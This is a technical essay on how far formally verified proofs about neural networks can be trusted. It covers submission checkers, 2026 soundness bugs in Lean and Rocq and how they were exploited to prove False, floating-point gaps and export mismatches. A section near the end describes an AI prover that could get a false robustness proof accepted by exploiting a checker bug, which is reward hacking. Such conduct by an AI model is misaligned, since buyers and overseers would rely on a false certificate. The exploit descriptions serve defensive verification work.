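People who accept proofs from strangers can automate the audit. *SafeVerify* compares a submitted Lean file with a file containing the required statements, and rejects the submission if any theorem or definition uses an axiom outside the standard three. It first rechecks the submitted proofs with the proof kernel, because Lean files can contain code that tampers with Lean's record of what the kernel has checked. The official leaderboard of PutnamBench, a benchmark of competition problems for AI provers, has used *SafeVerify* for some submissions. The tool does not check whether a submission makes the compiler replace a function with different code. Such a replacement doesn't affect ordinary proofs about the function, but it can change what the function does when run.

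### When the axiom list changes

A theorem's axiom list can change even if nobody edits the theorem or its proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line example. In Lean, "=" states that two things are equal, while "==" is a test that a program can run. The theorem says that if the test m % 2 == 0 returns true, then m % 2 = 0, where m % 2 is the remainder of m divided by 2. Lean 4.35.0 lists the axioms propext and Quot.sound for this theorem, and Lean 4.36.0 also lists Classical.choice.

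The proof relies on the fact that "==" agrees with "=" for natural numbers, and Lean searches its library for a proof of this fact. The new version no longer has the proof Lean used to find, so Lean finds another one that uses the axiom of choice, but the theorem still means the same thing.

Artificial Wasteland is a website with 26 AI-written Lean files, and most of the pages that cite them included a promise that the proofs do not use the axiom of choice. Under the new version, eight theorems did use it. Adding one declaration to each affected file fixed this. Most theorems about real numbers would not show such a change, because they already use choice, but a library update could also introduce a `sorry` or a new project axiom.

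Authors can guard against this by using the command #guard_msgs to record the expected axiom list in the file. The command reports an error if the printed list differs. They need to do this for each theorem that matters. A newer command, lake check, prints one combined list for a whole project, including Lean's own basic library. When Artificial Wasteland ran it on a project whose only theorem uses no axioms, it listed all three axioms.

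## How far the proof checker itself can be trusted

An axiom list shows what a proof assumes, if the proof kernel checked the proof correctly. But the kernel is also a program and can have bugs. A second program written to check the kernel could have bugs too, so developers usually keep the kernel small enough for people to read, test, or reimplement in another language.

A soundness bug is an error that lets a proof kernel accept a false statement. It does the same damage as a false axiom but is harder to notice. If a proof uses the false axiom about ReLU's slope at zero, Lean includes relu_slope in the list of axioms the proof depends on. But when *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) used such a bug to prove 0 = 1, Lean reported that the theorem "does not depend on any axioms".

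Anything can be proved from 0 = 1, just as anything could be proved from the ReLU axiom. But in this case the theorem could be false even after a reader has checked that the formal statement is exactly the intended one and that the axiom list contains nothing suspect.

Nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean's proof kernel during the life of Lean 3, according to Carneiro's *Lean4Lean*. For Lean 4, the developers added features to the kernel, such as fast arithmetic on large numbers and support for more complicated types, which introduced some bugs. Carneiro responded by writing lean4lean, a separate checker for Lean proofs, and started to prove that it follows the rules of Lean's logic. That work exposed one of the bugs in the official kernel.

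### January to July 2026

In January, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) presented a few lines of code that Lean accepts as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The code makes Lean treat −2³² as a natural number. The proof kernel's fast arithmetic then confirms both that this number is not greater than 2⁶³ − 1 and that it is not less than or equal to it. This is a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. The only axiom Lean listed for the proof was propext, which is one of its standard axioms.

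In March, AI-assisted searches found seven proofs of False in Rocq. "False" is the proof assistant's name for a statement that can't be true.

One Rocq bug that became public in 2026 involved recursion. A proof assistant has to reject recursive definitions that never finish. If it accepted f(n) = f(n) + 1, a user could subtract f(n) from both sides and get 0 = 1. Rocq therefore requires every recursive call to work on a smaller piece of the input. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72705 rocq* (2026), Rocq missed calls that a function made indirectly, by passing itself to a second recursive function. This made it possible to define a statement P that is the same as "not P". If P were true, it would also be false, so P must be false. But then "not P" is true, which means P is true as well, a contradiction. Rocq's assumption list showed nothing unusual. The security company VulnCheck credits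 the discovery to Tristan Stérin and Brossard, and Rocq's developers fixed the bug in version 9.2.0.

Red Hat describes another Rocq bug. A user could switch off a safety check for one part of a file, and the check was supposed to come back on at the end of that part. Rocq reported that the check was back on, but the proof kernel continued without it.

On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. Nobody had found an exception.

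Kumar's proof had no gaps marked by `sorry` and no extra axioms. Lean accepted it, and so did a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

### The bug behind the Collatz "disproof"

Lean users define many types by listing the ways to build their elements. For example, a tree could be a node together with a list of smaller trees. This is a nested inductive type, because the new type, Tree, appears inside an existing type, List. Lean's proof kernel handles such a definition by generating an auxiliary type, here a special version of List for trees, and working with that.

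List has a parameter, the type of its elements. Some types have a phantom parameter, which plays no part in building their elements. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof kernel dropped phantom parameters when it generated the auxiliary type. The kernel therefore never checked the expressions a user had supplied for them, so an attacker could supply a meaningless expression and use it to prove False.

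Nanoda did check these expressions, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression took a field out of a structure, nanoda did not confirm that the value was a structure of that kind. Kumar's proof used an expression of this kind, so the official proof kernel skipped it, and nanoda checked it but accepted it. Nanoda's bug had been public for about a week, and a fix was already out. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the bug report.

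An ordinary Lean file could not have triggered the bug, because the part of Lean that reads files checks the same expressions before passing them on. Kumar's proof used metaprogramming. The file contained a program that ran inside Lean and sent a definition straight to the proof kernel. Some Lean users suggested restricting metaprogramming, but de Moura considers this misguided, because an attacker could still write Lean's compiled files directly or change its memory. In de Moura's view, the proof kernel has to reject bad definitions wherever they come from.

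### More bugs in August

Daniel Selsam, who had led the Certigrad work and was by then at OpenAI, searched Lean's proof kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. It found several more mistakes, which Lean's developers fixed in a release on 10 August. A further release on 21 August fixed three new ways to prove False, which Selsam found with OpenAI's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) gives the details.

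One of the three bugs was in the proof kernel's record of expressions it had already found equal. If it had found A equal to B and B equal to C, it treated A and C as equal, even when a direct comparison would have failed. Its answers therefore depended on the order of earlier comparisons. An OpenAI agent used this to construct two different proofs of False.

Another bug involved the rule that all proofs of the same statement are equal. For this rule to be safe, users must not be able to extract data from a proof. For example, one can prove that an even number exists by giving 2 or by giving 4. These two proofs are equal, so if a user could extract the number from them, 2 would equal 4. The proof kernel prevents this by testing whether an expression is a proof, but for some malformed expressions the test returned "no" when it should have reported an error. Nanoda also accepted the resulting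 proof of False.

The third was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory and can reuse the memory when the count reaches zero. An attacker with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory could push the 32-bit counter past its limit, so that the runtime reused memory the proof kernel still needed. This could corrupt the kernel's data even though its rules were correct. Nanoda does not use Lean's runtime, so it was unaffected.

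### A runtime bug that does show up in the axiom list

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published in September by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a different runtime bug in Lean. One Lean function extracts part of a string. It is defined to return an empty string if the requested position is far beyond the end, but the compiled version returned the whole string for some enormous positions. A user could therefore prove by ordinary evaluation that the result was empty, and prove with native_decide, which runs compiled code, that it was not.

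The mistake here was outside the proof kernel and could be detected from the axiom list, which contained the three standard axioms and one that native_decide had added for this calculation. Anyone who rejects proofs with extra axioms would have rejected this one. The same check would have missed the memory-counter bug, because that bug corrupted the proof kernel itself.

### Checking the proof again somewhere else

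SafeVerify, the tool for judging submitted proofs, accepted a proof that used Hanson's false number because it read the number from Lean's compiled files exactly as it was in memory. SafeVerify's developer fixed this within hours. Comparator rejected the proof. It first exports the whole proof as text, then reads the text back in a separate process. In the text the number appeared as 4294967296, an ordinary natural number, and the proof failed. In the later discussion, Henrik Böving, who works on Comparator, described everyday Lean as a fast version that takes shortcuts on the assumption that the user is well-meaning. Comparator treats every file as potentially malicious.

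Exporting a proof blocks tricks that depend on the state of Lean's memory. Hulin's bug, for example, did not affect Comparator. But if the proof kernel has a wrong rule, running it again in a clean process gives the same wrong answer. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the Collatz bug also affected Comparator.

A checker that somebody else wrote can catch such a bug unless it has the same one. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because Carneiro had copied its treatment of inductive types from the official proof kernel. The verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT also had a bug in common, which came from a library they both used.

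### Paulson's objection

Lawrence Paulson, who created the first version of Isabelle, doubts that independent checkers are worth the resources they require. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (30 July 2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which one had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Nanoda, an independent checker for Lean, had just failed to catch such an error. Paulson also objects that Lean has to store complete proofs, which take up a lot of memory, to make independent checking possible.

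Isabelle follows a design by Robin Milner from about fifty years ago, in which theorems are a protected data type that only the functions implementing the rules of inference can create. The rest of the program can combine these functions in any way but cannot make a theorem without them, so Isabelle doesn't need stored proofs.

Paulson's larger complaint is that Lean and Rocq build too much into their proof kernels. The Collatz bug was in Lean's built-in treatment of inductive types, and several of Rocq's soundness bugs were in its built-in treatment of recursion. Isabelle instead constructs inductive types and recursive functions from a few basic principles, outside the kernel. The work is tedious, but a mistake in that code cannot lead to a contradiction, although it may make a construction fail. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommends the even simpler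 HOL Light and HOL4 to people who care most about soundness.

De Moura draws the opposite conclusion from the Collatz case, that independent checking works if people keep their checkers up to date. Kumar's proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs, and one of them already had a fix. De Moura also argues that stored proofs keep the checker separate from everything it should not rely on.

The August bugs mostly support de Moura on this point. Nanoda caught all the mistakes from Selsam's first search and both exploits of the faulty equality memory, but it missed the exploit that extracted data from proofs. In Rocq, VulnCheck describes a way to hide an unsafe step from the assumption list, but the standalone checker, coqchk, rejects the resulting file. However, people and AI systems built these exploits to find bugs, so none is a case of a second checker exposing a false theorem that somebody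 believed.

Several of the August fixes were in the same code for inductive types, which also supports Paulson's complaint about large proof kernels. Lean's developers have moved partly towards his approach. In August, Breitner released a tool that constructs every kind of inductive type from five basic ones and proves the usual rules for it as ordinary theorems. The tool catches both exploits of the equality memory. The developers are also simplifying the logic that the kernel must implement.

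### Con-leche and con-ron

Trusting a checker that had itself been proved correct would not depend on a second program having different bugs. Lean 4.35.0, released in October, includes such a checker, called con-leche. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem, as de Moura states it, is that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory.

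In such a model, each Lean type corresponds to a set, and each element of the type to a member of that set. Lean treats a statement as a type whose elements are its proofs, so a proof of False would correspond to a member of the set for False, which is empty. Therefore, if the theorem about Con-leche is right and the program runs as written, it cannot accept a proof of False, even from an author who is trying to trick it.

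The proof assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Lean's official proof kernel also checked the proof, so a soundness bug in the kernel could in principle have let through a wrong proof about con-leche. Despite this apparent circularity, the proof narrows the risk. Before con-leche, a bug in the official kernel could affect any proof that anyone submitted. Now the bug would have to have affected the proof about con-leche, which other people can recheck with nanoda.

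The theorem is about con-leche's source code, so Lean's compiler and runtime could still introduce errors. Breitner therefore had an AI translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. Rust has a different compiler and runtime, so the same error is very unlikely to affect both programs.

Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight processor threads, and executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official proof kernel. The command `lake check --paranoid` checks a project with the official proof kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. The command doesn't yet work for the largest AI-written projects, some of which run to tens of millions of lines. The mathematician behind Xena had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory just to compile Anthropic's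 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### What this means for a proof about a network

These bugs are unlikely to affect someone who writes an ordinary Lean proof about a neural network. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) points out that the three ways to prove False from late August all need deliberately constructed input, so they matter only for proofs from an untrusted source. The Collatz bug needed a program that bypassed Lean's usual checks. An honest author is far more likely to type a wrong sign in the network's definition or forget a hypothesis than to trigger one of these bugs.

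Arithmetic is a partial exception, because errors in it can occur without an attacker. Lean uses the GMP library for very large whole numbers, and versions of GMP before 6.3.0 have bugs that can give wrong results in rare cases. Lean's official Linux releases used version 6.1.2 until 21 August. A proof that checks a verifier's certificate with exact fractions can involve very large numbers, so it is more exposed to these bugs than a proof about derivatives. Rechecking the proof with a program that doesn't use GMP removes this risk.

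Checker bugs are a greater concern when an AI system writes the proof, especially if it keeps working until Lean accepts something. Suppose a company instructs an AI to prove that a network is robust around an image, but the network has a counterexample there, so no valid proof exists. If the company has fixed the statement and allows only the standard axioms, the AI can get a proof accepted only by exploiting a bug in the checker. Training that rewards every accepted proof would reward that exploit as much as a valid proof.

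AI systems can clearly find such bugs. After the Collatz case, de Moura predicted, in a comment that Brossard quotes, "This is going to keep happening." It is less clear whether AI systems will exploit these bugs without being told to. In December, Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try this in Lean unless explicitly asked to, only publicity stunts made to look as if one had. That is reassuring, but Breitner would not have seen exploits that nobody noticed.

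Such a trick would also be easier to miss in a theorem about a network. A claimed disproof of the Collatz conjecture attracted experts at once, and they found the trick in three days. A false claim that one classifier is robust around one image would surprise nobody, because it looks like thousands of true ones. Buyers of AI-written proofs should therefore recheck them in a separate process with up-to-date versions of several checkers, including con-leche, which takes a couple of minutes to check a proof the size of Mathlib or smaller.

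## Proofs about real numbers and networks that run in floating point

Suppose five proof checkers all accept a proof that the small network's output is at least 0.8 whenever x1 is between 0.9 and 1.1 and x2 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The theorem is true, because y = 2 · x2 in that region. But a program that runs the network in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic outputs about 0.79999995 for x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.4. This output is below 0.8 because the program rounds, and the theorem covers only the real-number model, in which every sum is exact.

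Most proofs about neural networks do not close this gap. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and CORA among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic in the network and in their own calculations.

### How 32-bit numbers round

A 32-bit floating-point number is a binary version of scientific notation. TorchLean's *Float32* describes a layout with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the digits. The first digit of an ordinary number is always 1, so the format gets 24 binary digits of precision without storing that digit. The gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. It is 2^-23, or about 0.0000001, between 1 and 2, and 2 between 2^24 and 2^25.

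After each operation, the hardware normally rounds the result to the nearest number in the format. The relative rounding error is the error divided by the exact result, and it is at most u = 2^-24, or about 6 × 10^-8:

|rnd(t) − t| ≤ u · |t|

This fails in two situations. Extremely close to zero the gaps stop shrinking, and results too large for the format overflow to infinity.

In the small network, the format stores 0.4 as roughly 0.400000006. The sum x1 + x2 then rounds down and the difference x1 − x2 rounds up, so the computed y is about 6 × 10^-8 too small, which puts it below 0.8.

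A subtraction can turn a tiny relative error into a large one. The number 2^24 + 1 lies exactly halfway between two numbers in the format, and the usual rule for ties picks 2^24. Therefore, in 32-bit arithmetic:

(2^24 + 1) − 2^24 = 0
(2^24 − 2^24) + 1 = 1

The only rounding error is in the first addition and is within the limit of u, but it is an error of 100% relative to the final result.

Floating-point addition is not associative, so the result depends on how the terms are grouped. A linear layer adds up hundreds of products, and libraries group them in whatever way is fastest on the hardware. *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* compares two independent compilers that ran the same training step from the same starting weights. For a simple digit classifier, the losses agreed to about 2 × 10^-7. For a network with batch normalization, which averages over about 100,000 numbers at a time,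 they agreed only to about 10^-4, because the compilers added the numbers in different orders.

Rounding can also break basic properties such as monotonicity. SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), is used in place of smooth functions such as the sigmoid because it takes less computation, and over the real numbers it never decreases. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give a counterexample in 32-bit arithmetic. SoftSign returns 0.9375 for an input of 15 but 0.93749994 for the slightly larger input 15.00000286, because adding 1 rounds the denominator up. So a proof that SoftSign is monotonic over the real numbers does not hold for the usual code.

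### When a proved margin survives

An inequality proved for the real-number model also holds for the program if its margin is larger than the floating-point error. TorchLean's *Float32 Soundness* states the rule its theorems use. If the exact output exceeds a threshold by more than ε, and the computed output is within ε of the exact one, the computed output also exceeds the threshold.

In the small network's original region, the sum, the difference and the output are at most 1.7, 0.7 and 1.2, respectively, so the total rounding error is at most about 3.6 · u, or 2 × 10^-7. The claim y > 0.5 has a margin of 0.3, so it also holds for the 32-bit program. The claim y ≥ 0.8 has no margin, because y is exactly 0.8 when x2 = 0.4.

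Rounding can make a classifier's winning score too low and a rival's score too high, so the gap between them has to exceed the sum of both errors. Large networks perform many more operations than small ones, and until recently hardly anyone bounded the total error, which this rule requires.

### Images that a verifier wrongly certified

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that leaving out rounding error mattered. They used MIPVerify, which computes an exact answer instead of a conservative bound, so it can verify a region that stops just short of a counterexample, with almost no margin for rounding.

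They trained two small convolutional networks, one for handwritten digits and one for colour photographs. For each network, they took 32 images that MIPVerify had verified as robust and darkened each one until the verifier could only just confirm its robustness. They then searched the verified region for an image that the actual program classified differently. They ran this search on five PyTorch implementations of convolution, some for ordinary processors and others for graphics processors, which made 320 cases.

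The search succeeded in 82 of them. The worst implementation used Winograd convolution, a faster algorithm with larger rounding errors. It failed in 32 of its 64 cases, compared with 8 to 18 for the others.

CROWN, which uses cautious bounds, did better on the same digits. It verified 29 of the 32 original images and none of the darkened ones. Its loose bounds protected it only by accident, and Jia and Rinard could still make it give a wrong answer about a network they had designed. They also warn against verifying robustness for changes of 0.1 and then claiming it only for changes of 0.09999. Nobody has shown that such a reduction is large enough to cover the rounding errors, and a network's designer can make those errors larger.

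### The same weights in different environments

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that verifiers analyze the network's exact computation when they should analyze the deployed program. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program can produce.

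Some verifiers guard against their own rounding errors with interval arithmetic, which rounds the lower end of every range down and the upper end up. The range always contains the exact result, but it may not contain the program's result. For example, a verifier that bounds 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 from left to right doesn't need to round anything and gets the range from 1 to 1, but a program that adds the 1 to 2^24 first outputs 0. Szász and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every standard rounding mode if the program may add in any order. Verifying in exact arithmetic does not help, because the exact answer is also 1.

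They also tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on versions of a digit classifier that they had manipulated to behave differently in different environments. Every verifier missed the bad behaviour in the version that depended on numerical precision and in the hardest of the three versions that depended on the order of addition. In one library, a manipulated network classified 98.11% of test images correctly when processing them one at a time, but only 0.11% when processing them in batches of ten.

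An honestly trained network is very unlikely to behave like this. But a company that receives a network and a valid proof about its real-number model from a stranger cannot rule out this behavior from the proof alone.

Szász and colleagues suspect finding the order that gives the largest or smallest sum is NP-hard, so a verifier probably cannot calculate the exact range of possible outputs efficiently. It can instead use a looser bound that holds for every order, as Murray's method does.

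### Murray's repair

The formally verified robustness certifier by Tobler and colleagues uses exact fractions to check that the predicted class c leads every other class i by more than L_i · ε, where L_i is an upper bound on how fast that lead can change. This bound is usually larger than necessary, so the required lead might also cover the network's rounding errors. Murray tested this and found 30 counterexamples for each of three image classifiers, but only at distances between about 4 × 10^-8 and 2 × 10^-6. At the usual distances of 0.141 to 0.3, a search around the certified test images found none.

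Murray then altered the weights so that rounding errors became about a million times larger while the exact function stayed almost the same. The altered digit classifier still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images. For 24 of those certified images, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the program classified differently. For the two other classifiers, Murray found the same failure for 204 and 370 certified images.

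Making L_i larger cannot solve this, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. For example, a program that computes (2^24 + x) − 2^24 returns exactly x in real arithmetic, so L = 1 is correct for the real-number model. In 32-bit floating point, the program outputs 0 for x = 1 and 2 for the next representable number after 1, so changing the input by about 10^-7 changes the output by 2.

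Murray therefore keeps L_i for the exact network and adds a separate allowance for rounding. The starting point is the standard model of a single operation, in which the computed result of x ∘ y is

(x ∘ y) · (1 + δ) + η, with |δ| ≤ 2^-24 and |η| ≤ 2^-150

The small number η is needed only for results very close to zero. The model assumes that the result does not overflow and that the hardware follows the usual rounding standard.

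The next step is a sum of n products, as in a linear layer. Each product goes through one multiplication and at most n − 1 additions, so it is rounded at most n times. Apart from the tiny η terms, the computed sum is

Σ_j w_j · x_j · (1 + δ_j), with |δ_j| ≤ (1 + u)^n − 1

For 784 inputs, the limit on δ_j is about 0.005%. It holds for every order of addition, because no product is rounded more than n times in any order. Murray's machine-checked proof in Rocq covers only addition from first to last, and the general case relies on a textbook result.

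A further theorem follows the error through the network. Let D_k be a bound on the distance between the exact and the computed outputs of layer k. The input is exact, so D_0 = 0, and after that

D_k = α_k · D_{k−1} + β_k

Here α_k bounds how much the layer can stretch an error it receives, and β_k bounds the new rounding error it adds. For 32-bit networks of the size Murray tested, α_k is only slightly larger than the layer's spectral norm. β_k grows with the size of the numbers in the layer. ReLU adds no rounding error, because it either copies a number or outputs zero. Before each step, the certifier also checks that nothing in the layer can overflow, because the rounding model does not apply when numbers overflow.

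Now write F for the scores that the program actually computes. The new check is

F_c(x) − F_i(x) > L_i · ε + E_i + E′_i for every other class i

where E_i bounds the rounding error in the gap at x, and E′_i bounds it at every input within distance ε. To prove that the check is enough, Murray goes from the computed gap at x to the exact gap at x, then to the exact gap at a nearby input, and finally to the computed gap there. These three steps can reduce the gap by at most E_i, L_i · ε and E′_i. If the gap is still positive, the program predicts the same class.

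The new certifier rejected every certificate for which Murray had found a counterexample. On ordinary 32-bit networks, it usually certified only slightly fewer inputs than the exact-arithmetic check. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified.

| Task | Ignoring the network's rounding | Allowing for rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
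| Clothing | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| Characters in 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| Particle physics | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| Colour photographs | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The last column uses a second run of each input in 64-bit arithmetic, where rounding errors are far smaller and easy to bound. Adding the bound on the 64-bit error to the measured distance between the two results gives a valid and usually much tighter bound on the 32-bit error at that input. The 64-bit run also gives tighter limits on the size of the numbers nearby.

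The loss was larger for the colour photographs because they contain more and larger numbers, which produce more rounding error, and because their certified distance is smaller. The length of a typical input is about 207 times the certified distance for the photographs and 35 times for the characters. Network size does not explain the difference, since the network for 62 classes of characters has the same architecture and lost only about one percentage point.

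A method that accounts for rounding can also be fast. Tobler and colleagues' exact method takes tens of hours to compute the spectral norms for the photograph classifier. Murray computes them in 19.5 seconds by using 64-bit arithmetic and adding a proven allowance for the rounding.

Low precision is a more serious limit, because the certifier could not certify a single input with 16-bit numbers. Manino and colleagues note that specialised hardware from Google, Nvidia and others tends to use 16-bit or even 8-bit formats. Many such chips multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, and Murray expects that modelling this would make useful certificates possible. The theory also does not cover activation functions that round, such as the sigmoid. The Rocq proofs cover the certifier's method but not its Python code.

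### Proved bounds and measured errors

Murray's bounds are tight enough to be useful, but not every correct bound is. *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* proves in Lean that rounding changes each output score of a digit classifier by at most 5,100. The classifier has 784 inputs, two layers of 512 neurons and ten output scores. When Koonce compared 32-bit and 64-bit versions of a training run, the measured change was 1.6 × 10^-5, about 300 million times smaller than the bound.

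The theorem assumes a rounding operation rnd that satisfies |rnd(t) − t| ≤ u · |t|. Ordinary 32-bit rounding satisfies this with u = 2^-24, except very close to zero. Exact arithmetic satisfies it with u = 0, so the assumption is not contradictory. Koonce also assumes a bound on the relative error of the exponential function in softmax, because no standard specifies how graphics processors must compute it. The size of that error comes from measurements.

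A rough calculation shows where the 5,100 comes from. The theorem uses only the fact that no weight is larger than 0.6. If every pixel were 1 and every weight 0.6, each number in the first layer would be 784 · 0.6, or about 470. Each number in the second layer would be 512 · 0.6 times as large, or about 145,000, and each output score would be larger again by the same factor, or about 44 million. Each number in the three layers is a sum of 784, 512 and 512 products respectively, so the relative error in a score can reach about 1,808 · u, or 0.011%, which is about 4,800 for a score of 44 million.

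Nothing like this happens in a trained network. Most weights are much smaller than the largest one, and positive and negative products mostly cancel. Rounding errors also go in both directions, but a worst-case bound must cover the case where they all add up. Each layer then multiplies the overestimate from the layer before.

A bound of 5,100 is useless for proving robustness, since the winning score would have to lead by 10,200. Murray's bounds avoid much of this exaggeration by using the spectral norm, which depends on all the weights together instead of only the largest one. The networks had also been trained to keep their sensitivity low. A measurement would be even tighter, but it covers only the inputs measured, and Murray's altered networks show that an attacker can make the results on other inputs much worse.

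Koonce also bounds the rounding error in training, and here ReLU needs extra care. If rounding turns a small positive input into a negative one, the backward function blocks a gradient that it should have passed on. In exact arithmetic, Koonce's theorem about ReLU required every input z_i to be nonzero. With rounding, the condition becomes

|z_i| > e

where e is a bound on the rounding error accumulated so far. An input of 0.00001 with a possible error of 0.00002 does not meet it, even though the input is not zero. In the measured run, none of 29.5 million ReLU inputs had the wrong sign. This is good evidence that sign changes are rare in ordinary training. It does not prove that the inputs met the condition with the proved value of e, which is far larger than the real errors.

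### Other ways to close the gap

A verifier can account for rounding in the ranges it computes instead of bounding the total error separately. George and colleagues proved in Lean that their 32-bit interval operations always enclose the exact result. To cover the 32-bit network as well, TorchLean has a theorem for small ReLU networks, in which the final range is widened by the network's error bound. Ranges that allow for rounding at every step can grow quickly. ERAN, an older verifier, computes such ranges, and in Murray's comparison its standard 32-bit mode could prove at most 0.02% of test images both robust and correctly classified on four of five networks.

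A bit-exact model defines every bit of each operation's result, so it avoids error bounds. Lean had no such model for its own floating-point numbers until August 2026, so its proof kernel could not calculate with them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) announces one, and the kernel can now confirm that 0.1 + 0.2 is not equal to 0.3 in 64-bit arithmetic. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Floating-Point Numbers*, the model covers basic arithmetic and square roots but not functions such as the sine. The evidence that it agrees with actual processors comes from extensive testing.

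Bit-exact calculation is slow, and reasoning about all inputs at once is harder still. One step of a robot-control example took George and colleagues about 1,212 seconds with their own bit-exact model and 0.015 seconds with the ordinary Python version. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers, which reason about the exact behaviour of C code, on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no answer for the rest. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

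Networks that use whole numbers have neither problem. Integer addition is exact as long as nothing overflows, so 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 1 in every order and on every machine. Jia and Rinard suggest a variant that still runs on floating-point hardware. If all weights and activations are multiples of fixed step sizes, every exact sum of products is a multiple of some number s. As long as the hardware's error stays below s/2, rounding its result to the nearest multiple of s removes the error. But a network that uses whole numbers is a different function from the original, so it needs its own verification, and it may be less accurate.

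If the order of addition is fixed, the program still rounds, but it rounds the same way every time. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is then practically sound for sums, provided that it uses the same order, precision and rounding as the program. A graphics processor can still compute many partial sums at once, because the order does not have to be sequential. But the verifier has to group the terms exactly as the program does, and a library update that changes the grouping invalidates the proof even if the weights stay the same.

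## From the verified model to the code that runs on the GPU

Rounding usually changes a network's outputs only slightly, but other steps between training and the hardware can turn the network into a different function. Engineers typically write and train a network in PyTorch, then export it as a computation graph, which lists the operations and the results each one uses. A compiler rewrites the graph and turns it into GPU kernels, the routines that run on the graphics processor. Most verifiers also read an exported graph, and they prove properties of that graph.

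### A valid certificate for the wrong graph

Some export tools run the program once on a sample input and record the operations it performs. George and colleagues warn that such a recording can miss conditions in the code. Suppose the author of the little network wrote ReLU as an ordinary Python condition, which returns t if t is positive and 0 otherwise, and exported the network with the sample input x1 = 1, x2 = 0.5. Both ReLU inputs are positive there, so the condition leaves no mark in the recording:

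h1 = x1 + x2
h2 = x1 − x2
y = h1 − h2

This graph computes y = 2 · x2 for every input, so a verifier can prove that y > 0.5 whenever x1 is between 0 and 1.1 and x2 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The certificate consists of the multipliers 1, −1 and 1 for the three equations, and even a checker with a machine-checked soundness proof would accept it. But for x1 = 0 and x2 = 0.4 the original program outputs 0.4, because h1 is 0.4 and ReLU turns h2 into 0, so the braking machine won't brake if it runs that program. George and colleagues point out that such a certificate is still valid, but not for the intended computation.

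Most mismatches have more ordinary causes. If a network was trained on pixel values between 0 and 1 and the deployed program passes it values between 0 and 255, a proof about changes of 0.02 covers almost none of the inputs the network receives. Layout errors arise because computers store a table of weights as a single list. The list 1, 2, 3, 4 gives a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) if the program reads it row by row, but rows (1, 3) and (2, 4) if it reads column by column. Both tables have the same shape, so the program runs without an error message. A test on the little network would not reveal the mistake either, because its first table of weights, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), is the same both ways.

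Language models process several sentences at once and pad the shorter ones with blanks, which a mask excludes from attention. Suppose a two-word sentence has two blanks after it and all four attention scores are equal. With the mask, each word gets a weight of 1/2. If the exported graph lacks the mask, each word and each blank gets 1/4, so half the weight goes to the blanks.

ONNX, a common format for exported networks, has numbered versions of its operator definitions. A tool that applies the wrong version to a file may compute a different function. The compiler then merges operations and regroups sums, which can change the rounding even if the compiler has no bugs.

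### One graph for running and proving

TorchLean, the Lean framework by George and colleagues, avoids the export step for networks written in Lean. Each operation in a network's graph has a tag, such as "linear" or "relu", and Lean has one definition for each tag. Lean can evaluate the same graph with exact real numbers, 32-bit numbers or intervals, so the network that runs and the network in the theorem have the same structure. The size of every table is part of its type, so Lean rejects a program that feeds 784 numbers into a layer built for 785. The mask is an input to the definition of attention, so a theorem about attention has to state which mask it uses. Types can't catch every mistake, such as swapping the rows and columns of a square table of weights, which leaves its type unchanged.

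Outside verifiers can still do the searching. The theorem that George and colleagues aim for has the form

check(G, Φ, C) = true ⇒ Φ(⟦G⟧)

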